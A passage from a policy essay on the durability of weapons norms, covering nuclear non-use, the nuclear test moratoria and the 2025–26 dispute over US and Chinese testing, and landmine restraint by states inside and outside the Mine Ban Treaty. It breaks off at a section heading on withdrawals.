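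The norm against using nuclear weapons has held up better than any norm against threatening to use them. In 2005 Tannenwald wrote that direct nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack had become practically unthinkable for American decision makers. Russia has since made such threats regularly during a war, so whatever norm existed against them has failed for at least one major power. Russian leaders have described when they would be entitled to an exception to the norm against use, but they have not claimed, as Dulles did, that nuclear weapons are ordinary. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, they dispute the norm's application and not its validity. However, a wide enough exception can have the same effect as rejecting the norm, and outsiders would find "a critical threat to sovereignty" much harder to recognise than the end of the state.

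### After a single use

The norm would not necessarily end if a state used one nuclear weapon. The taboo developed after two cities had been destroyed, and armies that had used poison gas in the First World War did not use it in battle in the Second. Much would depend on whether the attacker gained anything. A strike that won a war would make the weapons more attractive to other states. If the strike achieved little and left the attacker isolated, other governments might conclude that earlier governments had been right not to use nuclear weapons.

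If the victim's allies retaliated with nuclear weapons, they might restore deterrence by showing that such attacks bring the same in return. But they would also confirm that nuclear weapons have a normal place in war, and they would add a second user. To preserve the taboo, the response would have to punish the attacker by other means, such as conventional strikes, economic isolation and condemnation by states that normally stay neutral. It would have to be severe, because a mild response would suggest that the consequences of nuclear use are bearable. Smetana and Onderco recommend that Western governments keep telling Russia that NATO would respond forcefully to nuclear use, without specifying nuclear retaliation.

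Restoring the norm would still be harder than keeping it, because combatants who had crossed Schelling's line might not find another in time. The public's most durable objection to nuclear use, that it would set a precedent, would also be much weaker because the precedent would already exist.

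## Nuclear tests: a pause that failed in 1961 and one that has lasted since the 1990s

Governments have broken and rebuilt the norm against nuclear test explosions. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, counts 2,056 nuclear devices that eight countries set off in tests between 1945 and 2017 (*The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, 2025). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but the pause collapsed in less than three years. A second pause began in the early 1990s and has lasted for about three decades among the same powers. It is now under more strain than at any time since it started.

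### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. All three countries tested heavily that autumn, and testing stopped after the Soviet Union set off two more devices in the first days of November.

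No treaty supported the pause, and its terms soon loosened. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing from January 1960, though it would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had said that his country would not test unless the Western powers did.

France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and carried out three more tests by April 1961. Soviet diplomats complained that a NATO member was testing while its allies claimed to have stopped, and warned that the Soviet Union might resume its own tests.

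Meanwhile the Geneva talks stalled over inspections. In 1958 experts from both blocs had outlined a network of about 170 stations on land to identify explosions down to roughly five kilotons, but nobody built it. American scientists then worked out that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less, so a country might test without being detected even by that network. At the same time, with Eisenhower's approval, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran about three dozen secret experiments in which nuclear material briefly sustained a chain reaction and released a tiny amount of energy, which the US government did not count as weapons tests.

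The Soviet Union ended the pause openly, not through hidden testing. At the end of August 1961, two weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing Western threats and the French tests. It set off the first device on 1 September and more than 50 by the end of the year, including the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so the decision must have come well before the announcement. President John F. Kennedy responded with underground tests from 15 September and atmospheric tests from April 1962. There were 178 test explosions in 1962, more than in any other year.

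The Soviet Union broke the pause in public, so a better detection network would not have prevented this. It had strong military reasons to resume testing. By 1958 it had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States, and neither side had another reliable way to tell whether a new warhead would work. The French tests gave Khrushchev an excuse but were probably not his motive.

Public revulsion at fallout outlasted the failed moratorium. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty moved testing underground, which removed most of the fallout that people had protested against, and testing continued for almost thirty years. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet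 tests unilaterally in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987.

### How the present pause began

The second moratorium began with a popular movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests. The movement pressed Moscow into closing the Semipalatinsk test site, and in October 1991 Gorbachev declared a one-year pause. American campaigners persuaded members of Congress from both parties to introduce a matching bill, which passed as part of a larger spending act. President George H. W. Bush objected to the test provisions but signed the act in October 1992, vowing to undo them the next year. He lost the election a month later. The last American test, Divider, had taken place under the Nevada desert on 23 September, and the law stopped the next one when preparations were almost complete.

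The law bars American underground tests after September 1996, but the ban lifts if a foreign state tests after that date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Other states have tested since then, so for most of the present pause, American restraint has been a policy that each president chose to continue.

France had also paused in 1992, but in June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a last series of up to eight tests in French Polynesia. His government wanted to finish work on a warhead and collect the data it needed to simulate explosions afterwards. People rioted in Tahiti, consumers in Australia and New Zealand boycotted French goods, and the UN General Assembly deplored the testing. France stopped in January 1996 after six explosions and later dismantled its Pacific test site. The outcry may have shortened the series, but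 the French government could also say that it had the data it needed. China kept testing until July 1996 and then declared its own moratorium.

### A treaty that never entered into force

Negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the summer of 1996. They worked by consensus and India refused to agree, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history from an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual end to a disarmament negotiation.

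The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. By September 2026, according to the Russian news site Vesti, 179 of the 188 signatories had ratified. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, so the signatories have some legal duty not to test. No treaty body can yet order an inspection to check that they comply.

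The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Opponents doubted that the weapons laboratories could maintain ageing warheads without test explosions, or that the unfinished detection network would detect secret tests. Both doubts were reasonable at the time. Progress at the laboratories and on the network has since considerably eased them, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

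India and Pakistan challenged the new norm within two years. India carried out five explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. The UN Security Council condemned both. Each government soon announced a moratorium, and the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the General Assembly that his country had thereby accepted the treaty's basic obligation. The United States was free under its own law to respond with a test but did not. Only Pakistan followed India in testing, whereas in 1961 one power's breach had set off a rush of testing by the others.

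North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. It tested six between 2006 and 3 September 2017, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. It announced a halt in 2018. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, said in January 2020 that he no longer felt bound by the halt, but the country is not known to have tested since. Spaulding (2026) calculates in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that on 14 January 2026 the world passed its previous record for the longest time without a nuclear explosion. He argues that testing has become something that only "bad actors" do. North Korea's isolation supports this, but it was isolated before 2006, and its tests did give it a working arsenal. The restraint of the large nuclear powers is better evidence for the norm, though by then they had another reason not to test.

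### A substitute for explosions

In 1958, a government that stopped testing gave up most of its ways to improve its warheads. By the 1990s, the richest nuclear states could do much of that work without an explosion.

The American programme, known as stockpile stewardship, dates from 1993. Scientists take warheads apart, examine how their materials age and run computer models of how the warheads would explode. They check the models against records of more than a thousand past tests and against subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress a piece of plutonium that is too small, or arranged in the wrong way, to sustain a chain reaction. The laboratories use supercomputers to compare the results with data from before 1992, according to the Exchange Monitor, a nuclear trade publication. In one recent experiment in Nevada, instruments recorded over two hundred channels of data,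 according to NNSS, which runs the site. An earlier experiment, Armando, compared cast plutonium with wrought plutonium. The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by August 2025 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

These methods suit the questions designers now ask. Spaulding writes that the advanced nuclear states no longer wonder whether their weapons will go off, but want to know about small departures from the intended yield, which are hard to study with a single test explosion. Every year since 1996, the directors of the American weapons laboratories have assessed the stockpile and found no technical need to test. Goodman and Mallin, two former US officials who worked on nuclear policy, report that they did so most recently on 22 September 2025. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency responsible for the warheads, told Congress in 2025, "I would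 not advise testing" (Giacomo, 2025, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*).

The substitute also let the laboratories keep their scientists and budgets without testing, so they had less reason to lobby for tests. The agency asked for $4.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering in 2026, an increase of $1.1 billion in one year.

However, a simulation that fits past tests can be trusted only for designs similar to those tested. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that even the most experienced states would probably need several explosions of more than a kiloton each before deploying a strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had tested. If the United States or its rivals decide they want such weapons, simulation will no longer be an adequate substitute for testing. Some analysts already worry that the American warheads now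 in development will lead to demands for tests.

### Who would gain from a return to testing

Some countries have far more experience of nuclear testing than others. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, or 1,054 including those it shared with Britain. The Soviet Union carried out 715, France 210, Britain and China 45 each, North Korea six, India three and Pakistan two. (The tallies for India and Pakistan count several simultaneous explosions as one test.) One more test might teach a great deal to a country that has carried out 45, but little to one that has carried out a thousand.

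Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, concludes that the United States and Russia would lose the most if testing resumed and that China arguably has much more to gain than either. She still thinks China is extremely unlikely to test first while the other two hold back. These incentives make the present pause more stable than the earlier one in an important respect. The power that broke the pause in 1961 was behind and had the resources to catch up quickly. Today the leading power has its own interest in keeping the pause, and the country with the most to gain from testing would have to accept the blame for ending it.

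The size of the explosions complicates this argument. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 2002 what countries could achieve at different yields, and the Arms Control Association reprints the estimates. In the simplified version below, a boosted weapon is a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel added to raise its yield, and a primary is the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon.

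| Yield (TNT equivalent) | Could a state hide it? | Less experienced states | More experienced states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 tons | Probably | Check, with difficulty, that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion | Make the same check and confirm designs with yields of about 10 tons |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Probably | Make the same safety check | Confirm designs with yields of about 100 tons |
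| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | In some circumstances | Make modest improvements to simple fission weapons | Test small compact weapons and partly develop primaries |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Unlikely | Develop low-yield boosted weapons and eventually some primaries | Develop and fully test boosted weapons and some primaries |
| Above 20 kilotons | No | Eventually develop full thermonuclear weapons | Develop new kinds of thermonuclear weapons |

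Experienced designers can do more than beginners with tests small enough to hide easily, because they know what to look for. Such tests would therefore help Russia more than Pakistan. The big gains for less experienced states come from explosions that everyone would detect, so an open return to full testing would favour them. China has far less test data than Russia but has advanced laboratories, so it might benefit from both small secret tests and full testing.

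### The detection network

Most of the monitoring network that was missing in 1958 now exists. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, which has more than 300 stations around the world and is over 90 percent complete. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, some detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Seismologists can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from two masses of rock slipping past each other. Radioactive gas leaking from the site can then show that the explosion was nuclear.

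The CTBTO's monitoring system detected all six North Korean tests. The CTBTO says the system can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion above about 500 tonnes of TNT, a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It often records much weaker events, but its data may not be enough to identify their cause. Governments also have satellites, spies and their own seismic stations, some of which are more sensitive than the CTBTO's in particular regions.

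A state might raise the detection threshold by decoupling, the method American scientists worked out during the first moratorium. It would detonate the device in a large underground chamber, where air absorbs part of the shock before it reaches the rock. Digging a large enough chamber in secret is difficult, and becomes harder as the yield increases. According to the 2002 estimates, concealment is unlikely above one or two kilotons.

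This is close to good enough for military purposes, because a rival could not secretly carry out the series of large tests that a new strategic weapon would require. But the norm forbids every nuclear explosion, including those that nobody can confirm from a distance, and most of the present dispute is about those.

### What "zero yield" forbids

During the treaty talks, the nuclear powers disagreed about how large an explosion the ban should allow. Their proposed limits ranged from about two kilograms of TNT to a hundred tons or more. In 1995 President Bill Clinton's administration decided to press for a ban on explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted it. Schelling's argument about poison gas applies well here, since zero was the only limit that did not invite haggling.

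The American reading of zero depends on whether a nuclear chain reaction dies out or grows. Each time a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out and is called subcritical. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows and is called supercritical. Small differences in this average compound with each round. At an average of 0.9, a thousand splits lead to only about five in the fiftieth round (1,000 × 0.9^50), while at 1.1 they lead to more than 117,000. The United States, Britain and France allow subcritical experiments and treat any supercritical one as a forbidden explosion, however little energy it releases.

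The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define either term. Russia and China each say they observe a moratorium, but according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution (2026), they have not specified what they count as a test. The Arms Control Association maintains that all the main negotiators understood the ban to cover supercritical experiments. It points to a 2017 article in which Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, and the head of the CTBTO wrote that the treaty forbids explosions "whatever the yield". The article is good evidence of how Russia interprets the treaty, but it leaves some doubt. A government could agree that every explosion is forbidden and still deny that a supercritical experiment releasing only as much energy as a firework is an explosion. The United States took much the same position during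 the first moratorium.

Scientists in the tunnel can therefore tell exactly whether an experiment was subcritical or supercritical, but it is almost impossible for anyone outside to tell. An experiment that releases the nuclear equivalent of two kilograms of TNT, alongside a larger charge of chemical explosive, looks from a distance like one that releases no nuclear energy. This uncertainty affects trust more than the military balance. The National Academy of Sciences found in 2012 that such tiny tests could have some benefit for Russia, which has long experience of them, but would probably not give it new strategic capabilities. They would add little to what American laboratories already know. Tests of one to a hundred tons would be more useful. According to the same study, they could help all three powers modernise their arsenals and develop low-yield weapons, which also put the most pressure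 on the norm against nuclear use in war.

The United States has accused Russia since 2019 of breaking the zero-yield standard. That May, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. When a reporter asked whether Russia was carrying out tests above that limit, he said only that it had the capability. In its reports since then, the State Department has been firmer about Russia and has expressed concern about China, whose test site at Lop Nur is closed to outsiders. The United States did not publish evidence that others could check for either set of charges.

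### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's announcement

The United States and Russia had both begun to loosen their commitments before the present crisis. In 2018 the first Trump administration gave up the goal of ratifying the treaty. In May 2020 its officials discussed a quick test to pressure Russia and China in arms talks, according to The Washington Post, but they did not go ahead. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification. Russian officials said they wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified the treaty, and promised not to test unless the Americans did. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running.

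On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The heads of the weapons laboratories had reported only weeks earlier that they did not need tests, and the Energy Department, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion, so some observers thought that Trump had confused testing warheads with testing the vehicles that carry them. But Goodman and Mallin note that Project 2025, a policy programme that the conservative Heritage Foundation wrote for the next Republican president, had already recommended testing nuclear weapons.

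Trump and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, then described the order differently. On 2 November Wright said that the tests would be "noncritical" and would involve parts of a weapon that the United States already tests. In an interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that the United States would test too. By February 2026 the administration had moved towards Trump's version. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would return to testing, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and would take China or Russia as its standard. He gave no date and said the decision was Trump's.

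What "equal" testing would allow depends on what other countries have done, and the administration has not settled this publicly. According to the Hoover Institution's analysis, matching the alleged Russian experiments might mean yields of about two kilograms of TNT. Matching the test that the United States attributes to China would mean ten tons or more, about five thousand times as much.

### The accusation against China

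Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made that accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. He said that China had carried out explosive tests, had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide them. He gave one date, 22 June 2020. Yeaw later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day. He said it looked like a single explosion and did not fit an earthquake or mining. He estimated the yield at ten tons, or more if China had muffled the blast.

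China called the charges "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, first said its system had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. After Yeaw gave details, Floyd confirmed that the system had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below the 500-tonne threshold and nobody could determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. The location is also disputed. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) write in a briefing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that Yeaw placed the event at the Lop Nur testing grounds. Rusten puts the two events more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the site.

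Yeaw may have had secret intelligence that Floyd did not, so the two accounts could both be true. The charge still warrants caution, because the State Department reported in April 2025, almost five years after the event, that it had identified no new problems with the test moratoria, and the specific charge came only after Trump had announced that the United States would match other countries' tests. If China did set off a ten-ton device, it broke the zero-yield rule and went to some trouble to conceal the test. The concealment would suggest that China expected consequences if caught, since it would have had less reason to hide the test if it thought the norm was dead.

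Inspectors could have gone to Lop Nur if the treaty were in force. It is not in force because nine states have not completed ratification, including the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which denies it. The accusation cannot be settled without an inspection, and after six years inspectors might find little anyway.

### Preparations and the latest statements

Russia, China and the United States all keep the ability to test again. Satellite pictures that CNN published in 2023 showed new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at their old test sites. Some of this work may serve subcritical experiments, and outsiders cannot easily tell it apart from preparation for a test. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months for a simple demonstration and 36 months or more for a test with full instruments, at a cost of several hundred million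 dollars. Such preparations would be hard to hide, so Congress and other governments would probably have more warning than Kennedy had in 1961.

Even research on detecting tests arouses suspicion. In October 2023, American scientists exploded 16.3 metric tons of chemical explosives in a chamber in Nevada to learn how a small underground test would register on sensors, and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned two more experiments for 2026 and 2027. Russia has questioned what the United States is doing in Nevada. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reports a further blast, meant to help detect the kind of hidden test that the United States accuses China of carrying out.

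Putin answered Trump in November 2025 by asking his officials for proposals on preparing for tests. His spokesman quickly explained that they were to consider whether preparations were advisable, not to start them. At the UN that autumn, the United States cast the only vote against the yearly resolution supporting the test ban treaty, which it had never opposed before. Russia and China voted for the resolution. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was warning that even contemplating a return to testing was dangerous.

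No government had openly resumed explosive testing by mid-November 2026. In *The CTBT at 30*, remarks from that October, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American charges. According to the newspaper *AiF*, Russia's foreign ministry said in September that Russia still observed the moratorium the Soviet Union had begun, though the ministry's spokeswoman called Trump's order a direct threat to it. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, said on 15 November that Russia would respond if other countries resumed testing.

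Neither Washington nor Moscow defends testing as a normal right. Each says it would test only if another country had tested first, and in that sense both still accept the norm. Khrushchev made a similar promise in 1959 and kept it until he wanted to test again. A conditional promise is safest when everyone can see whether the condition has been met. Today any of the three powers could justify a test by citing an explosion too small for outsiders to confirm, and the other two could not disprove the claim.

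Technical experts have proposed a fairly cheap remedy in which instruments beside an experiment count neutrons to show whether a chain reaction sustained itself. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American warhead agency, said that the United States was open to letting other countries observe its subcritical experiments with radiation detectors if they allowed the same in return. Such visits would not require the treaty to enter into force. Three governments that suspect one another would have to open their most secret laboratories, but each would have a way to show that it had kept to zero yield.

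## Landmines: restraint by states outside the ban treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. Several states that never joined, including the United States, went for years without using, exporting or making these mines, although the treaty doesn't bind them. The treaty may have influenced these governments even though they rejected it, or they may only have had little use for the mines. Since 2022 some governments have come to see the mines as more useful, which makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart.

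### A treaty made without the great powers

In the mid-1990s governments tried to limit landmines through the UN convention on conventional weapons, where every state had to agree, but the heaviest users of mines would accept only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. He worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities and activist groups that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). It needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, and entered into force in March 1999. The nuclear test ban treaty, which needs ratification by 44 named states, has still not entered into force.

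Members promise never to use the mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot attach reservations to the treaty. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends.

The ban covers mines that the victim sets off. Members may still use two partial substitutes: mines that a soldier fires by hand when he sees the enemy, and mines laid against vehicles. The legal distinction between victim-triggered and hand-fired mines is clear, but some mines can be used either way. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey, describes a Russian mine called the MOB that troops can either fire on command or rig so that the victim triggers it, and only the second use falls under the ban.

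American negotiators asked for exceptions to the treaty in September 1997. They wanted to keep the mines that helped defend South Korea and the antipersonnel mines that the United States packed together with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path by hand. The other governments refused, and President Bill Clinton did not sign.

### A mixed record outside the treaty

More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines. ICBL counts as many as 40 that have stopped, including four outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). Twelve non-parties remain on ICBL's list of producers, but its researchers think that only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are making or developing the mines. Singapore's one known manufacturer said in 2015 that it no longer made them. At least 70 armed groups, which cannot sign treaties, have also promised since 1997 to stop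 using the mines.

Most non-parties avoid attacking the treaty in principle. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting it, and no country voted against the resolution until 2023. In December 2024, 173 countries voted for it, 14 abstained and only Russia opposed it. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, these governments claim an exception without disputing the rule. Singapore voted for the resolution but came closer to disputing the rule by arguing that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban may do more harm than good.

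But votes are a poor guide to conduct. Myanmar has voted for the resolution since 2022, while its army has been laying more mines than before. The army has used mines every year since the ICBL's first survey in 1999. In 2019 a defence official told the survey's researchers that small garrisons mine the ground around their camps and around communications towers. The survey also includes reports of soldiers forcing villagers to walk ahead of them through mined areas, and of officers demanding payment from farmers whose cattle set off mines.

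Russia laid mines in Chechnya in the years after the treaty was signed, and Ukraine says Russia has used them extensively on Ukrainian territory since 2014. India and Pakistan mined their border during a military standoff in 2001 and 2002. North Korea and Iran have laid mines along their borders more recently. Global Rift writes that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years, which is accurate for the United States but greatly overstates Russia's restraint.

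### American policy since 1992

The United States began restricting antipersonnel mines before the ban treaty existed. It stopped exporting them in October 1992, and in 1994 President Clinton called at the UN for their eventual elimination. He declined to sign the treaty, but in 1998 he set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. He decided to give up long-lasting mines after 2010 but keep mines that self-destruct after a set time, which the Pentagon calls "non-persistent". His successors have changed the policy four times.

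| Policy | Where American forces may use antipersonnel mines | Production and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (Obama) | Only on the Korean peninsula | No production or purchase; export moratorium continues |
| 2020 (Trump) | Anywhere, if the mines are non-persistent and a regional commander approves | Production allowed again |
| 2022 (Biden) | Only on the Korean peninsula | No production, purchase or export |
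| 2025 (Trump) | Anywhere, if the mines are non-persistent and a regional commander approves | 2022 policy rescinded, with a detailed policy to follow |

The treaty makes no exception for non-persistent mines. A typical American model explodes by itself after four hours, two days or fifteen days, and if that fails, its battery eventually runs down. Such mines probably kill fewer civilians in the long run. But compliance with a rule that allowed them would be much harder to check, because someone who finds a mine cannot tell how its timer is set or whether the timer works.

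American conduct changed far less than American policy. Abramson writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines, transferred none except to Ukraine in 2024, and used them in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. According to TRT World's *US land mines seen scattered in Iran pose 'extreme danger' to civilians* (2026), which cites Pentagon records, special operations troops set out the mines in Afghanistan while they waited for helicopters.

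US policy from January 2020 to June 2022 let commanders use non-persistent mines almost anywhere, and the ICBL put the United States back on its list of producers. Nobody has reported any American use or production from those years, even though no written prohibition was holding American forces back.

### How a treaty might restrain states that reject it

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price studied the campaign against landmines. For most of the twentieth century, armies had treated mines as ordinary equipment that needed no special justification. Activists publicised the number of maimed civilians and tied the issue to rules that governments already accepted, above all the rule that an attacker must distinguish civilians from soldiers. Price calls this use of existing rules grafting. It shifted the burden of proof, so defence ministries had to explain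 publicly why they needed mines, whether or not their governments later signed the treaty. In later work, Price argued that a norm was emerging beyond the treaty's members, partly because states outside it had begun to excuse or deny their use of mines.

Adam Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) gives more weight to the treaty itself. Governments that go ahead without the great powers can write a simple, demanding rule because they do not have to bargain over exceptions. Once most states have joined, diplomats and journalists judge every state by that rule. A non-party that cares about its standing may then adopt parts of the rule and feel obliged to justify not following the rest. Before the recent withdrawals, the United States also faced practical pressure because every other NATO member belonged to the treaty and could not help American troops lay mines.

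The wording of American policy supports Bower. Outside Korea, the Obama and Biden administrations adopted most of the treaty's main duties, and Biden's also promised not to help other countries do anything the treaty prohibits. A government would be unlikely to base its own rules on a treaty it had refused to sign unless the treaty had become the accepted standard.

Sceptics reply that the United States gave up very little. In 1996 a Red Cross (ICRC) study of 26 conflicts since 1940 concluded that antipersonnel mines had limited military value, and 15 retired American commanders signed an open letter calling for a ban. In 2002 Congress's audit office reported that American forces had scattered about 118,000 antipersonnel and antitank mines during the 1991 Gulf War. The armed services could offer no evidence that these had killed enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or even slowed anyone down.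 Some American commanders had been reluctant to use the mines because they might trap or kill their own troops. In the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, where American patrols moved constantly among civilians, mines would have been even less attractive.

Korea is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. It was the one place where American war plans assigned antipersonnel mines a specific role, and no president gave them up there. The export moratorium also counts against a purely legal explanation, because it came five years before the treaty. The ICBL was founded only in the month the moratorium began, although some of its member groups were already at work.

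Both accounts are probably right in part, because a norm can reduce the military's need for a weapon. Officers who do not expect permission to use mines stop buying them and training with them, and find other ways to do the same work. Finland joined the treaty in 2012, and in 2022 its defence forces said they did not see mines as a critical capability and had adapted their operations to existing agreements. A survey of military opinion that year would have found low demand for mines, which the treaty had helped to produce.

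### Why the mines looked more useful after 2022

Russia's use of antipersonnel mines in Ukraine is the most widespread in decades, according to ICBL's researchers, who have identified at least 13 types, some made as recently as 2021. Russian troops scatter mines by rocket and drone and also lay them by hand. As of February 2026, about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, almost a quarter of its territory, might contain mines or unexploded ordnance, according to Ukrainian government figures. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that mass use of mines has given Russia an asymmetric advantage.

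Defence leaders disagreed about what this meant for other armies. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, advised against leaving the treaty. He argued that antipersonnel mines were only a small part of a system of obstacles, that they did little against mechanised infantry, and that minefields needed watching day and night. In November 2024 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that Russian commanders had stopped leading with armoured vehicles and were sending soldiers forward on foot, so Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Both men could have been right, since the value of an antipersonnel mine depends on how the enemy attacks.

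Austin was defending a decision to supply Ukraine with the mines. The Biden administration announced transfers on 20 November and 2 December 2024, without disclosing types or quantities. The transfers were apparently the first American exports of such mines since the 1992 moratorium, and they contradicted Biden's 2022 policy. Officials called them a limited exception and said that the mines were non-persistent and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas.

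Russian engineers made a similar claim in 2015 about their POM-3 mine, which has a sensor that detects footsteps. They said it would be able to tell soldiers from civilians. Such claims now come up in talks on autonomous weapons, and advocates of precise nuclear weapons argue in much the same way. This reasoning threatens any norm that forbids a whole class of weapons.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the Mine Ban Treaty but never finished destroying its stocks, which it was required to do by June 2010. Investigators have looked into reports that Ukrainian forces fired rockets carrying antipersonnel mines into the area around Izium in 2022, when Russia occupied the city. Ukrainian volunteers have raised money on social media to 3D-print 10,000 small mines for drones to drop. As late as June 2025, the government told the treaty's other members that it was keeping to its obligations.

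In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it had suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. In the explanatory note to the suspension law, Ukraine relied on a general rule that a state may suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that when it joined, it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it. The ICBL rejects this argument. The treaty applies "under any circumstances", so an invasion is one of the situations its drafters had in mind, and a rule against leaving during a war would mean little if a government could suspend the treaty instead. The other members agreed at their meeting in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow suspension.

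Ukraine's legal case looks weak, but its complaint about fairness is serious. The Mine Ban Treaty has no escape clause like the one several powers attached to the 1925 ban on gas warfare, so a member must obey it even while an invader mines its fields. This protects civilians, who suffer whichever side laid the mine. It also means reciprocity does nothing to support the norm. Russia gained an advantage by staying outside the treaty, and Ukraine's membership gave Russia no reason to hold back.

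### Five withdrawals

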